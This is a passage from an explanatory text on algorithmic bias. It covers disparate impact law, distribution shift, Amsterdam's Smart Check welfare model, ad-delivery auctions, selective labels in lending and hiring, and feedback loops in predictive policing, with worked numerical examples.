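American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact covers rules that apply to everyone but disproportionately exclude one group, regardless of intent. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a high-school diploma and test results that kept out far more Black than White workers, and it could not show that either measured the ability to do the job. In 1991 Congress wrote the principle into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which governs employment.

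The call centre would probably escape a claim of disparate treatment, because it did not use gender or choose the model to exclude women. A claim of disparate impact would proceed in three steps:

1. The applicants show that the use of work gaps causes the lower selection rate for women. An impact ratio of 0.70 would help them, since federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign.
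2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If it succeeds, the applicants can still win by identifying an effective, less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

The employer cannot add points to women's scores to correct the difference, because that would be disparate treatment of men. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because too few Black firefighters had qualified, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). An employer may discard results on racial grounds only with strong evidence that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact. Choosing a better prediction target or dropping an unnecessary variable before using the model is legally safer than adjusting its results by group.

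EU law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment on a protected ground, and it does not require a hostile motive. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Keeping staff is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be about whether the call centre needs to count work gaps to achieve it. The EU directive on equal treatment of men and women in employment also classes less favourable treatment related to pregnancy or maternity leave as discrimination, so women whose gaps were maternity leave might have a more direct claim.

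Both legal systems come closest to the first two philosophical accounts. An applicant does not have to prove that past injustice caused her work gap, and proving it would not be enough to win the case.

The US government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give such cases low priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII against private employers, moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. In November 2025 the federal consumer finance regulator proposed removing disparate impact from its fair-lending rules. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations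 that receive its funding, including many police forces and courts. In January 2026 the housing department proposed withdrawing its own disparate-impact regulations.

An executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress, so the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII remained in force and rejected applicants could still sue. But they would have to sue without the help of the commission's investigators, who can demand an employer's records before a lawsuit begins. Without those records, an applicant may never discover that the model counted her work gap against her.

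## How can a system that tested well be biased where it is used?

A test measures how a system performs on the cases its developers collected. The institution that adopts the system applies it to other people, often in another place and years later, and its staff decide what to do with the outputs. Error rates that were equal across groups in the test can diverge in use, even though nobody has changed the model.

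### The wrong setting and the wrong reading

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London describe transfer context bias, one of two biases that come from how people use an algorithm. It arises when someone uses an algorithm outside the setting its developers intended, where it may no longer meet the statistical, moral or legal standards that apply. A self-driving car built for American roads would drive badly in Britain, where traffic keeps to the left. The problem is harder to see when a health system moves an algorithm from a research hospital to a rural clinic. The clinic has different patients, so the predictions will probably be less accurate. If the algorithm also assumes that the clinic has the research hospital's resources, its advice on who should get care may be morally wrong too.

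If the developers had meant the car for the whole world but collected only American data, Danks and London would attribute the same failure to biased training data. The distinction helps to assign responsibility, since in this case the developers collected the wrong data, while in the other the buyer misused the product. But developers often do not state the intended setting, which makes it hard to say whether they or the buyer made the mistake.

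Interpretation bias, a mismatch between the information an algorithm produces and the information its user needs, can occur even in the intended setting. Danks and London imagine a monitoring system that gives each person a "surveillance value". The number might mean that the person's identity is uncertain, that they are probably doing something suspicious now, or that they resemble past offenders. A user who mistakes one meaning for another will watch the wrong people. A judge in Broward County who took a high COMPAS score to mean the same risk for a woman as for a man would have made a similar mistake, because women with high scores reoffended less often.

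People also often mistake a predictor for a cause. A hospital's model may give a drug a large weight in predicting death because doctors prescribe it to the sickest patients. The prediction can be accurate, but if a manager withdrew the drug to save lives, more patients might die.

### What can change between the test and the use

Statisticians call any difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it scores later distribution shift. If x is a person's features, such as school results, and y is the outcome, the shift may be in p(x), the mix of people; in p(y), the base rate; or in p(y | x), the chance of the outcome for people with given features. Each can create a gap between groups in a different way.

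A change in the mix of people matters when a model predicts better for some people than for others. Suppose the college's model is right about 95% of recent school-leavers and 70% of older applicants, who left school long ago. In the test data, older applicants made up 10% of both the urban and the rural group, so accuracy was 92.5% for each. The college then advertises in the villages, and half of the rural applicants are now older. The model is as accurate as before for both recent school-leavers and older applicants, but its accuracy for rural applicants falls to 82.5%, while its accuracy for urban applicants stays at 92.5%.

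Base rates can change how likely a flag is to be correct, even when the error rates stay the same. Suppose a screening test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of people who have a disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of healthy people unflagged. Both figures are the same for every group. The developers tested it on data in which half of each group had the disease, but a health service now uses it on two groups in which the disease is much rarer.

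| Per 1,000 people | Either group in the test | Group A in use | Group B in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 500 | 100 | 40 |
| Correctly flagged | 450 | 90 | 36 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 90 | 96 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 10% | 50% | 73% |

With p for the base rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

(1 − p)(1 − specificity) / [(1 − p)(1 − specificity) + p × sensitivity]

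As the base rate p falls, there are fewer sick people to flag correctly and more healthy people to flag by mistake. In a group with a lower base rate, a larger share of the same test's flags are therefore wrong.

An auditor who compared only false positive rates would find 10% in both groups, just as in the trial. The test also wrongly flags a similar share of each group as a whole, 9.0% of group A and 9.6% of group B. But a flag is right less often in group B. A doctor who remembers from the trial that nine flags in ten were right will trust a flag too much in both groups, and more so in group B. This may not matter much if a flag leads to a second blood test, but if it leads to surgery, patients in group B have a serious complaint.

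The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, but they may not. A research hospital may see advanced cases that are easy to detect, while a clinic sees the disease in its early stages, when it is harder to detect.

When the relation between features and outcomes changes, a model's predictions can become wrong even for the kinds of people it was trained on. If the college switched to evening classes, which rural students could not reach by bus, perhaps only half of the rural applicants with a score of 0.70 would complete the course, down from 70%. The college would still admit them at the old rate, and more of them would leave without a qualification.

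These problems need different repairs. If only the base rate has changed, the developers can rescale the scores. If the mix of applicants has changed, more data on older applicants may help. If the relation itself has changed, the college needs outcomes from students on the evening course, or it could provide a bus. Several changes tend to happen together, and the college may not know which ones have occurred until a year's students have finished or dropped out.

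### Moving a fair model to another hospital

Researchers can study such a move directly with chest X-rays, because hospitals in several countries have released large collections of them with some information about the patients. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used six of these collections and extended parts of the analysis to images of skin and eyes. They measured how much a model's error rates differed between groups of patients on data from the same source as its training data, and then whether the model was still fair on X-rays from elsewhere.

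Earlier work had shown that a model can infer a patient's demographic characteristics from an X-ray. Yang and colleagues found that models trained to detect disease use this information as a shortcut. If a certain disease is more common among older patients at one hospital, signs of age in the image help the model guess the diagnosis there. The model is then more likely to miss the disease in young patients who have it.

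Several training methods reduce the use of such shortcuts, and they did narrow the gaps on data from the original source. But the models that were fairest at home were often not the fairest elsewhere. Some simple arithmetic helps to explain why:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + (change in error for group 2 − change in error for group 1)

Suppose a model misses a disease in 10% of men and 12% of women, a gap of two percentage points. At another hospital, with different scanners and patients, its miss rate rises by three points for men and nine for women, so the gap grows to eight points. Eliminating the original gap would still leave a gap of six points at the new hospital, because that correction doesn't change how the move affects each group.

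The study also compared ways of choosing a model without data from the new hospital. Choosing the models that encoded the least demographic information often gave fairer results there than choosing those with the smallest gap between groups at the original hospital. This can help a developer who cannot test everywhere, but it does not guarantee fairness at any particular hospital. Some of the measured change may also come from the labels. Several public X-ray collections use software to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and hospitals write reports differently, so a model can appear to make new errors when the standard for a diagnosis has changed.

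### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam made an unusually careful attempt to build a fair model for screening welfare applications, and the model's results changed when the city began using it. The city started designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to help decide which applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to do fewer investigations, find real problems in a larger share of them, and avoid bias. Dutch officials had good reason to worry about bias, because over six years the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of child-benefit fraud. The government resigned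 over the scandal in 2021.

#### Building the model

The most detailed analysis is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and asked the city to run further tests. Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. They did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background. The city also dropped age after its Participation Council, a body of residents and advocates, objected to it, and tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. The model added up each feature's contribution in a way that staff could inspect, and it flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

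The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half carried the label "investigation-worthy", a judgement the city admitted was partly subjective. Caseworkers using the old process flagged only about 7% of people. Nobody knows exactly how many of the other applications contained serious errors, but the share was probably far below half.

A mismatch of this size changes what a score means. Suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of ordinary applications deserve investigation, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1, in the training data. Multiplying this by the odds that an ordinary application deserves investigation, 0.07/0.93, gives odds of about 0.096, or a 9% chance, so an official who read 0.56 as "more likely than not" would be badly wrong. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance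 of deserving investigation, the city would have had to set the threshold at about 0.94.

#### Choosing and meeting a standard of fairness

The city chose to equalise what Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. It reasoned that needless investigations harm applicants, so no group should bear more than its share of these investigations. The figures for the original model show how much the assessment of bias depended on this choice.

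| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, among all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but by the fourth, the share of flags that were wrong, it was biased against Dutch applicants. The city considered that last measure too narrowly concerned with efficiency. Its choice is defensible for a system whose main harm is the investigation itself.

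The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few institutions do before introducing a model, and found that they tended to err in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

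The developers then reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. This technique usually gives each group the share of investigation-worthy cases it would have if nationality and the label were unrelated. For example, if 200 of 500 Western applicants and 300 of 500 non-Western applicants were investigation-worthy, the target would be 250 in each group. Each investigation-worthy Western case would get a weight of 250/200, or 1.25, and each non-Western one a weight of 250/300, or 0.83. The two weights would be swapped for cases that did not deserve investigation. In the weighted data, half of each group is investigation-worthy, so features that merely indicate nationality are less useful for predicting the label.

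The gap by nationality almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved scrutiny. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, its public description of the model, the city wrote that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic. Lighthouse Reports found at least one exception. The original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they fared worse by comparison after the reweighting. The city had not looked at whether applicants had children.

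#### The pilot

According to Lighthouse, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, nearly 1,600 in total, this time with real consequences. (According to the city's own pages, the pilot began in April.) The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants. The original model had wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often.

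Reporters and officials disagree about how well the model worked otherwise. Lighthouse found that it led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The quality of the comparison is also in doubt, because accounts of how the model was used conflict. In the Pulitzer Center's account, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse says that the model fully replaced the old process, which left the city with nothing to compare it with.

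Nobody has established why the gaps reversed. The low threshold is a likely reason for the excess of flags, and Lighthouse points out that the city could easily have raised it. The threshold and the change in base rates are less convincing reasons for the reversal by nationality. Dividing the second row of the table above by the third shows that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating. With such a mix of cases, the false positive shares are equal only if the false positive rate is about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. Among ordinary applicants, most of whom have made no serious error, the false positive share and the false positive rate are nearly the same. If the reweighted model had been tested on a similar mix and its error rates had then held steady, it would have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often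 in the pilot. The reverse happened, so something else probably changed, such as the kinds of people applying, the relation between their features and their errors, or the way investigators judged them.

Chance is another possible explanation, especially for the gap between women and men. We can't tell from the published percentage how many people it represents. If 800 women and 800 men had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, the gap would be about 22%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model had instead wrongly flagged 195 women and 160 men, chance alone would do so only about 4% of the time. A pilot of this size can catch a large bias but may leave a moderate one in doubt. The earlier tests are also somewhat uncertain, because the city ran Lighthouse's analyses on its own computers and could not fully reproduce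 the original results.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted another 12 months to test and refine it. Hans de Zwart, an adviser to the city, recommended stopping. He argued that the model carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project because he could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024.

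The decision returned applicants to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told reporters that he found this difficult. He had a point, because the city stopped the model when it could not be sure the model was fair, and it already had evidence that the caseworkers were not. But the inconclusive pilot did not show that the model would treat people better, and the city would have had to keep experimenting on welfare applicants to find out.

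### When the market decides who sees an advertisement

Unlike the city of Amsterdam, which controlled the whole process, an advertiser on a social media platform controls very little of it, because the platform decides who sees an advertisement partly by auction. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied a field test of an advertisement promoting careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The advertiser ran it in 191 countries and intended it to reach men and women alike. The platform showed it to over 20% more men than women, according to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute.

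The evidence pointed to price as the reason men saw the science career ads more than women did. Many advertisers want to reach women, particularly those aged 25 to 34, so showing them ads costs more. Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* attributes the higher price to women's larger role in household purchases. Slides on the study from the Technology Policy Institute (2017) reject three other explanations: that women were less likely to click, that they used the platform less, and that the algorithm reflected underlying sexism.

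Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women are online, and the careers advertiser bids up to five cents to appear on anyone's screen. Rival advertisers bid less than five cents for 60% of the men but for only 50% of the women. The careers advertisement is therefore shown to 6,000 men and 5,000 women, or 20% more men than women, even though the advertiser bid the same for everyone. The women it missed saw other advertisements, perhaps for shoes, because those sellers bid more.

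Testing the advertisement or its targeting instructions could not have revealed the gap, because it depended on what other companies were bidding. The advertiser could pay more to reach women through a separate campaign, but for a job advertisement that could count as disparate treatment. Lambrecht and Tucker found the same price pattern on other major platforms. Tucker told Scientific American that the problem would affect any product or service, including housing, insurance and health care.

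Higher prices cannot account for everything that later audits found. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) explains that auditors need to compare pairs of advertisements, because the audience of a single advertisement cannot show whether the delivery algorithm is biased. Two comparable job advertisements that run at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, face much the same competition for women's attention. A difference between their audiences is then more likely to come from the platform's estimate of who will find each one relevant. Audits have found bias by race, gender and age in the delivery of advertisements, including those for jobs and housing.

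Auditors often have to infer people's race or gender from other information, and their mistakes can make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose 60% of the people who see one advertisement are Black, compared with 40% for the advertisement it is paired with, and the auditor misclassifies one in five Black people as not Black and one in five other people as Black. The measured shares will be 56% and 44%, so a gap of 20 percentage points will look like one of 12. In a small audit, that could hide real discrimination. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* offers a correction that models how these mistakes carry over from the target audience to the people who see the advertisement.

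After the earlier audits, legal action led Meta, the owner of Facebook, to change how it delivers advertisements for housing, employment and credit. The changes did not cover education advertisements. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) tested how Meta delivers advertisements for real schools and found evidence of racial discrimination there too.

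## How do a system's own decisions distort the data it learns from?

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on applications that its staff had chosen to investigate. If caseworkers had rarely investigated a certain kind of application, the developers had little evidence of how often it contained errors. Many institutions have similar gaps in their data, and these can grow once a model is retrained on the results of its own decisions. Such retraining creates a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions affect its own later inputs, training data or measured outcomes.

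Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers on such loops and sorted them by what the decision changes:

- A sampling loop changes who takes part. People whose accents a voice assistant misunderstands may stop using it, so the company collects even fewer recordings of those accents.
- An individual loop changes the person. A news feed may shift readers' opinions toward the articles it recommends.
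- A feature loop changes what is on record about a person. Someone who gets a loan and repays it ends up with a higher credit score.
- A model loop changes which cases enter the training data. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan.
- An outcome loop changes the result that the model was trying to predict. Charging a supposedly risky borrower more interest makes default more likely.

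A single lender can set off all five. Emergent bias is Friedman and Nissenbaum's term for bias that appears only in use, and feedback explains how it can grow. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) treats emergent bias as a product of feedback, which is too narrow, since the college's move to evening classes caused emergent bias without any feedback loop.

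The distortion can also shrink. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform with two groups of users who were equally interested in an item. At the start, the platform's data underestimated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round of recommendations added accurate click data, and the underestimate eventually almost disappeared. They also simulated a model loop, in which the platform learned about a user's interest only if it had recommended the item. Its predictions soon became accurate for the group with more interest, because that group got most of the recommendations. Predictions for the other group stayed poor for much longer and improved only because a few members happened to get recommendations too.

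The model loop is the simplest to analyse because it does not require anyone to change their behaviour. It occurs when the institution learns from some of its decisions but not others.

### Why wrongful rejections go uncorrected

Researchers call outcomes "selective labels" when an institution records them only for people who received a certain decision. An employer sees the job performance only of people it hired, and a court learns only about released defendants whether they reoffend. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from medical testing, child welfare, financial auditing and content moderation.

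The college could fill in all four cells of its confusion matrix only because the example assumed it could learn how rejected applicants would have done. In practice, it would know that 450 of the 500 people it recommended completed the course, but not how many of the 500 rejected applicants would have done so. It could still calculate the selection rate and the positive predictive value, but not the base rate, the accuracy or the false positive rate.

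A lender can learn from only one of the two kinds of mistake it makes. It sees the default when it approves someone who cannot repay, but it never finds out when it rejects someone who would have repaid.

Suppose that people in two groups are equally likely to repay a loan, with a true rate of 80% in both. The lender doesn't know this. It makes five loans to each group and then stops lending to any group in which fewer than 70% of borrowers repaid. A group therefore keeps its access to credit if four or five of its first five borrowers repay:

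5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.737

Each group has about a 26% chance of losing access. The chance that exactly one of them does is 2 × 0.263 × 0.737, or 39%. If that happens, the lender's records would show a clear difference between two groups that are the same. The excluded group gets no more loans, so its record stays permanently at three repayments out of five, or worse.

The opposite mistake corrects itself. A third group with a true repayment rate of 50% has a 19% chance of passing the test. If it passes, the lender will keep lending to it and, after 100 loans with about 50 repaid, will know that the decision was wrong.

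The rule also turns an unbiased estimate into a biased one. After five loans, the share repaid is right on average, at 80%. For groups that pass, the estimate moves closer to 80% as the lender makes more loans. For groups that fail, it stays where it was, which is 55% on average. In the long run the average estimate is therefore

0.737 × 0.80 + 0.263 × 0.55 = 0.73

so its statistical bias is −0.07. Good luck wears off as more evidence comes in, but bad luck is permanent.

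All of this can happen without prejudice, since the lender applied one rule to everyone and its records were accurate. The result is still hard to defend, because people lose access to credit over a few strangers' bad loans, and the lender loses profitable customers. Groups with a short credit history are most at risk, since five bad loans would hardly matter to a group with thousands on record. If a group's history is short because lenders used to refuse its members, the rule also compounds that earlier injustice.

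If the lender made 20 loans to each group before applying the rule, the chance of wrongly excluding a group would fall to about 9%. But the lender would also make 15 more loans to every group that really does repay too rarely.

Lenders seldom know how large the problem is, because measuring it requires lending to people they would normally reject. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a lender that normally accepted 20–40% of applicants but had approved some loans at random. The researchers could therefore compare a credit model's measured performance on previously accepted borrowers with its performance on a representative sample of applicants.

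Testing on accepted borrowers made the model look better than it was. In a simulation, the share of bad loans among applicants the model would approve appeared to be 1.4% but was about 21%. The distortion was smaller on the Monedo data, where estimates of that share were off by 3.6 percentage points. A method that included rejected applicants, by estimating how likely each was to default, cut the error to 1.3 points. Training the model with guesses about rejected applicants helped less. The best such method reduced the share of bad loans from 23.9% to 22.1%, and several others made the model worse.

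Kozodoi and colleagues did not compare demographic groups, so their results show a statistical bias but not which groups it affects. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) has some evidence on this from the Australian bank CommBank. People from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of loan applications but 19.7% of funded loans, and the bank could observe defaults only on funded loans. The gap is modest, and the bank's decisions may not explain all of it, because some applicants turn down the terms they are offered.

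### Exploration and exploitation in hiring

A lender that always makes the loans that look best is exploiting what it already knows. It could also explore, which means choosing an option partly to learn about it. Suppose three of a group's first five borrowers repaid, and the lender makes another 45 loans to the group anyway. If the group's true repayment rate is 80%, there is a 95% chance that its observed rate will rise to at least 70%. If the true rate is 50%, the lender will lose money, and the borrowers who default may be worse off than if it had turned them down.

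Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied this trade-off using the records of a Fortune 500 company recruiting for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They compared how the company's recruiters and two algorithms chose applicants for a first interview. Both algorithms estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed and updated their estimates as results came in. The first, an ordinary supervised model, chose the applicants with the highest estimates. The second added a bonus to each estimate, with larger bonuses for more uncertain estimates, a method known as an upper confidence bound.

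For example, suppose a model puts one applicant's chance at 30%, give or take 2 points, and another's at 25%, give or take 8. The supervised model picks the first applicant. If the exploring model adds a bonus equal to the margin of error, the applicants score 32 and 33, so it picks the second. Once the company has interviewed enough people like the second applicant, the margin shrinks and so does the bonus. Similar applicants will then get interviews only if the results of those earlier interviews justify it.

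| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms found far more people whom the company would hire than its recruiters did, but the supervised model more than halved the share of interviews that went to Black and Hispanic applicants. The exploring model more than doubled that share, though its hiring rate was about five percentage points lower than the supervised model's. A company that looked only at the hiring rate would choose the supervised model and might never learn about the applicants it passed over.

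The study had a selective-labels problem of its own, because nobody knows whether the company would have hired applicants it never interviewed. Li and colleagues dealt with this using three methods, all of which favoured the algorithms. First, they checked the algorithms' scores against the results of applicants who were interviewed. Second, they estimated the results of the others from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. Third, they used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were stricter than others. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters were not picking up signs of quality that the data lacked.

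These are still estimates from past records, and the company did not use either algorithm to choose interviewees. Being hired is also an imperfect measure of quality, because it depends on the judgement of the company's interviewers. If they were biased, both algorithms learned from biased labels. Performance ratings and promotions, available for a small number of recruits, gave some reassurance about this.

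Exploration favours applicants who are unfamiliar to the institution. At this company, they included many Black and Hispanic applicants; at another, they might include people from foreign universities. The main version of the exploring model used race, ethnicity and gender as variables, which could expose an American employer to a claim of disparate treatment. A version without these variables still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had, so an employer might get much of the benefit with less legal risk.

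### Where police look for crime

Exploration benefits a job applicant who gets an unexpected interview, but it is less welcome when the decision is where to send the police. The feedback loop also works differently in policing, because a police department collects more data about a neighbourhood it suspects, while a lender stops collecting data about a group it doubts.

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that a department can decide where to patrol. PredPol, one of the best-known products, adapted a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and it calculates the expected rate of crime in an area at time t as

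rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over the crimes recorded there at times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the forecast by an amount that depends on θ, and this increase fades at a speed set by ω. The department patrols the areas with the highest forecasts, officers record the offences they come across, and those records raise the next forecast for the same areas. Similar offences elsewhere go unrecorded unless somebody reports them.

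In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested what this could mean for drug offences in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

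Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent police to the places where arrests were already concentrated. Black people would have been subject to targeted policing at about twice the rate of White people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

That disparity came from the original records, without a feedback loop. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran the simulation again and added 20% to the number of crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent police. The gap between the forecasts for the targeted areas and those for the rest of the city kept growing. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, they were interested in ordinary statistical bias in crime data and showed that it could lead to policing that unfairly targets minorities and poor neighbourhoods.

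The 20% was an assumption, and the news organisation The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use any forecasts PredPol had issued. PredPol reasonably replied, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not forecast drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. So the Oakland results show what the algorithm would do with badly skewed records, but they are weaker evidence about burglary or car theft, which victims usually report themselves.

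### A loop in an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically when such a loop gets out of control. In their simplest model, a department has one officer and two areas, A and B, and residents report no crimes. An urn contains a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area it represents and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

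Suppose that crime is equally common in both areas, but the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones. The officer has a 60% chance of going to A, so on average 60% of new records also come from A, and nothing pulls the split back toward 50%. Ensign and colleagues show that A's share of patrols eventually settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers. With six and four balls, the share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 600 and 400, it is almost certain to settle close to 60%, so the original imbalance is more likely to persist when the history is longer.

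Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A department that wanted to match patrols to crime would send the officer to B 52.4% of the time, but in the model, B's share of visits approaches 100%. Each black ball leads to slightly more new balls than each red one, so B's share tends to rise as long as A gets any patrols.

This result describes the very long run. If each area starts with 50 recorded crimes and the officer makes one visit a day, B's share would take about 180 years to reach even 60%, leaving chance aside. The loop works faster when the areas differ more. Ensign and colleagues also simulated 1,000 days in two Oakland neighbourhoods with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and let old records gradually drop out. The first neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with practically all of them.

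Reports from residents weaken the loop considerably, because they arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. If the department gives equal weight to reports and the officer's own discoveries, and both reflect the true crime rates, then B's share settles at 53.6% under Ensign and colleagues' formula, only slightly above the correct 52.4%. The first of the two Oakland neighbourhoods would get about 60% of patrols. The danger is therefore greatest for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession.

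Crime reports are also biased if some communities call the police less often than others. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which forecasts based on victims' reports identified too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes. Residents there would get less protection than they needed, which is also unfair.

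### Weighting by the chance of being observed

The imbalance in the urn comes from counting recorded crimes without adjusting for how often officers visit each area. Suppose an officer makes 90 visits to A and 10 to B, and finds a crime on 20% of visits to each. The records will contain 18 crimes in A and 2 in B. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the officer's discoveries, with a larger share discarded in the area that gets more patrols. Because the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the department keeps each discovery from A with a probability of 10%, and each one from B with a probability of 90%. On average that leaves 1.8 crimes from each area, which correctly reflects their equal crime rates.

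Statisticians more often keep all the records and give each one a weight equal to 1 divided by its chance of being observed. This is called inverse-probability weighting, and Horvitz and Thompson introduced it for surveys in 1952. Write yᵢ for the outcome of a case and πᵢ for the probability that the institution would observe it. The estimated total is then

total = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the cases that the institution did observe. A case with a one-in-ten chance of being observed counts ten times when it appears, so on average it counts once. In the example, the estimates are 18/0.9 = 20 crimes for A and 2/0.1 = 20 for B.

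When Ensign and colleagues applied their correction to the records they fed into PredPol's algorithm, its forecasts fluctuated around the correct split between the two neighbourhoods. Without the correction, the forecasts varied wildly from one simulated year to the next. A police department could use the correction without changing the software, because the correction only filters the input data.

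Reweighting increases the variance. With ten visits to B, the estimate of 20 crimes has a standard error of about 13, compared with 4 for A. One more discovery in B would raise its estimate by 10. This is the bias-variance trade-off again, and sometimes the reduction in bias does not justify the added variance. In the Monedo data, reweighting accepted borrowers gave estimates of a model's performance that were no better overall than those from ignoring rejected applicants.

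Weighting also requires knowing why some cases went unobserved. If a lender's decisions depend only on information in its files, it can estimate each applicant's chance of approval. But if loan officers also rejected people because of something they noticed but did not record, approved applicants may differ from rejected ones with identical files, and no weight based on those files will correct for that. Weighting also does not help if the records are wrong, for instance because police overlook offences in one area that they would record in another.

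Reweighting cannot help when the chance of observation is zero, because there is no data to weight. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that a reweighted sample of accepted borrowers still contains nobody of the kind that the lender always rejects. The group that lost access after five loans now has no chance of being observed, so the lender can correct its mistake only by making some loans to the group or getting repayment data from another lender.

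### The trial in Los Angeles

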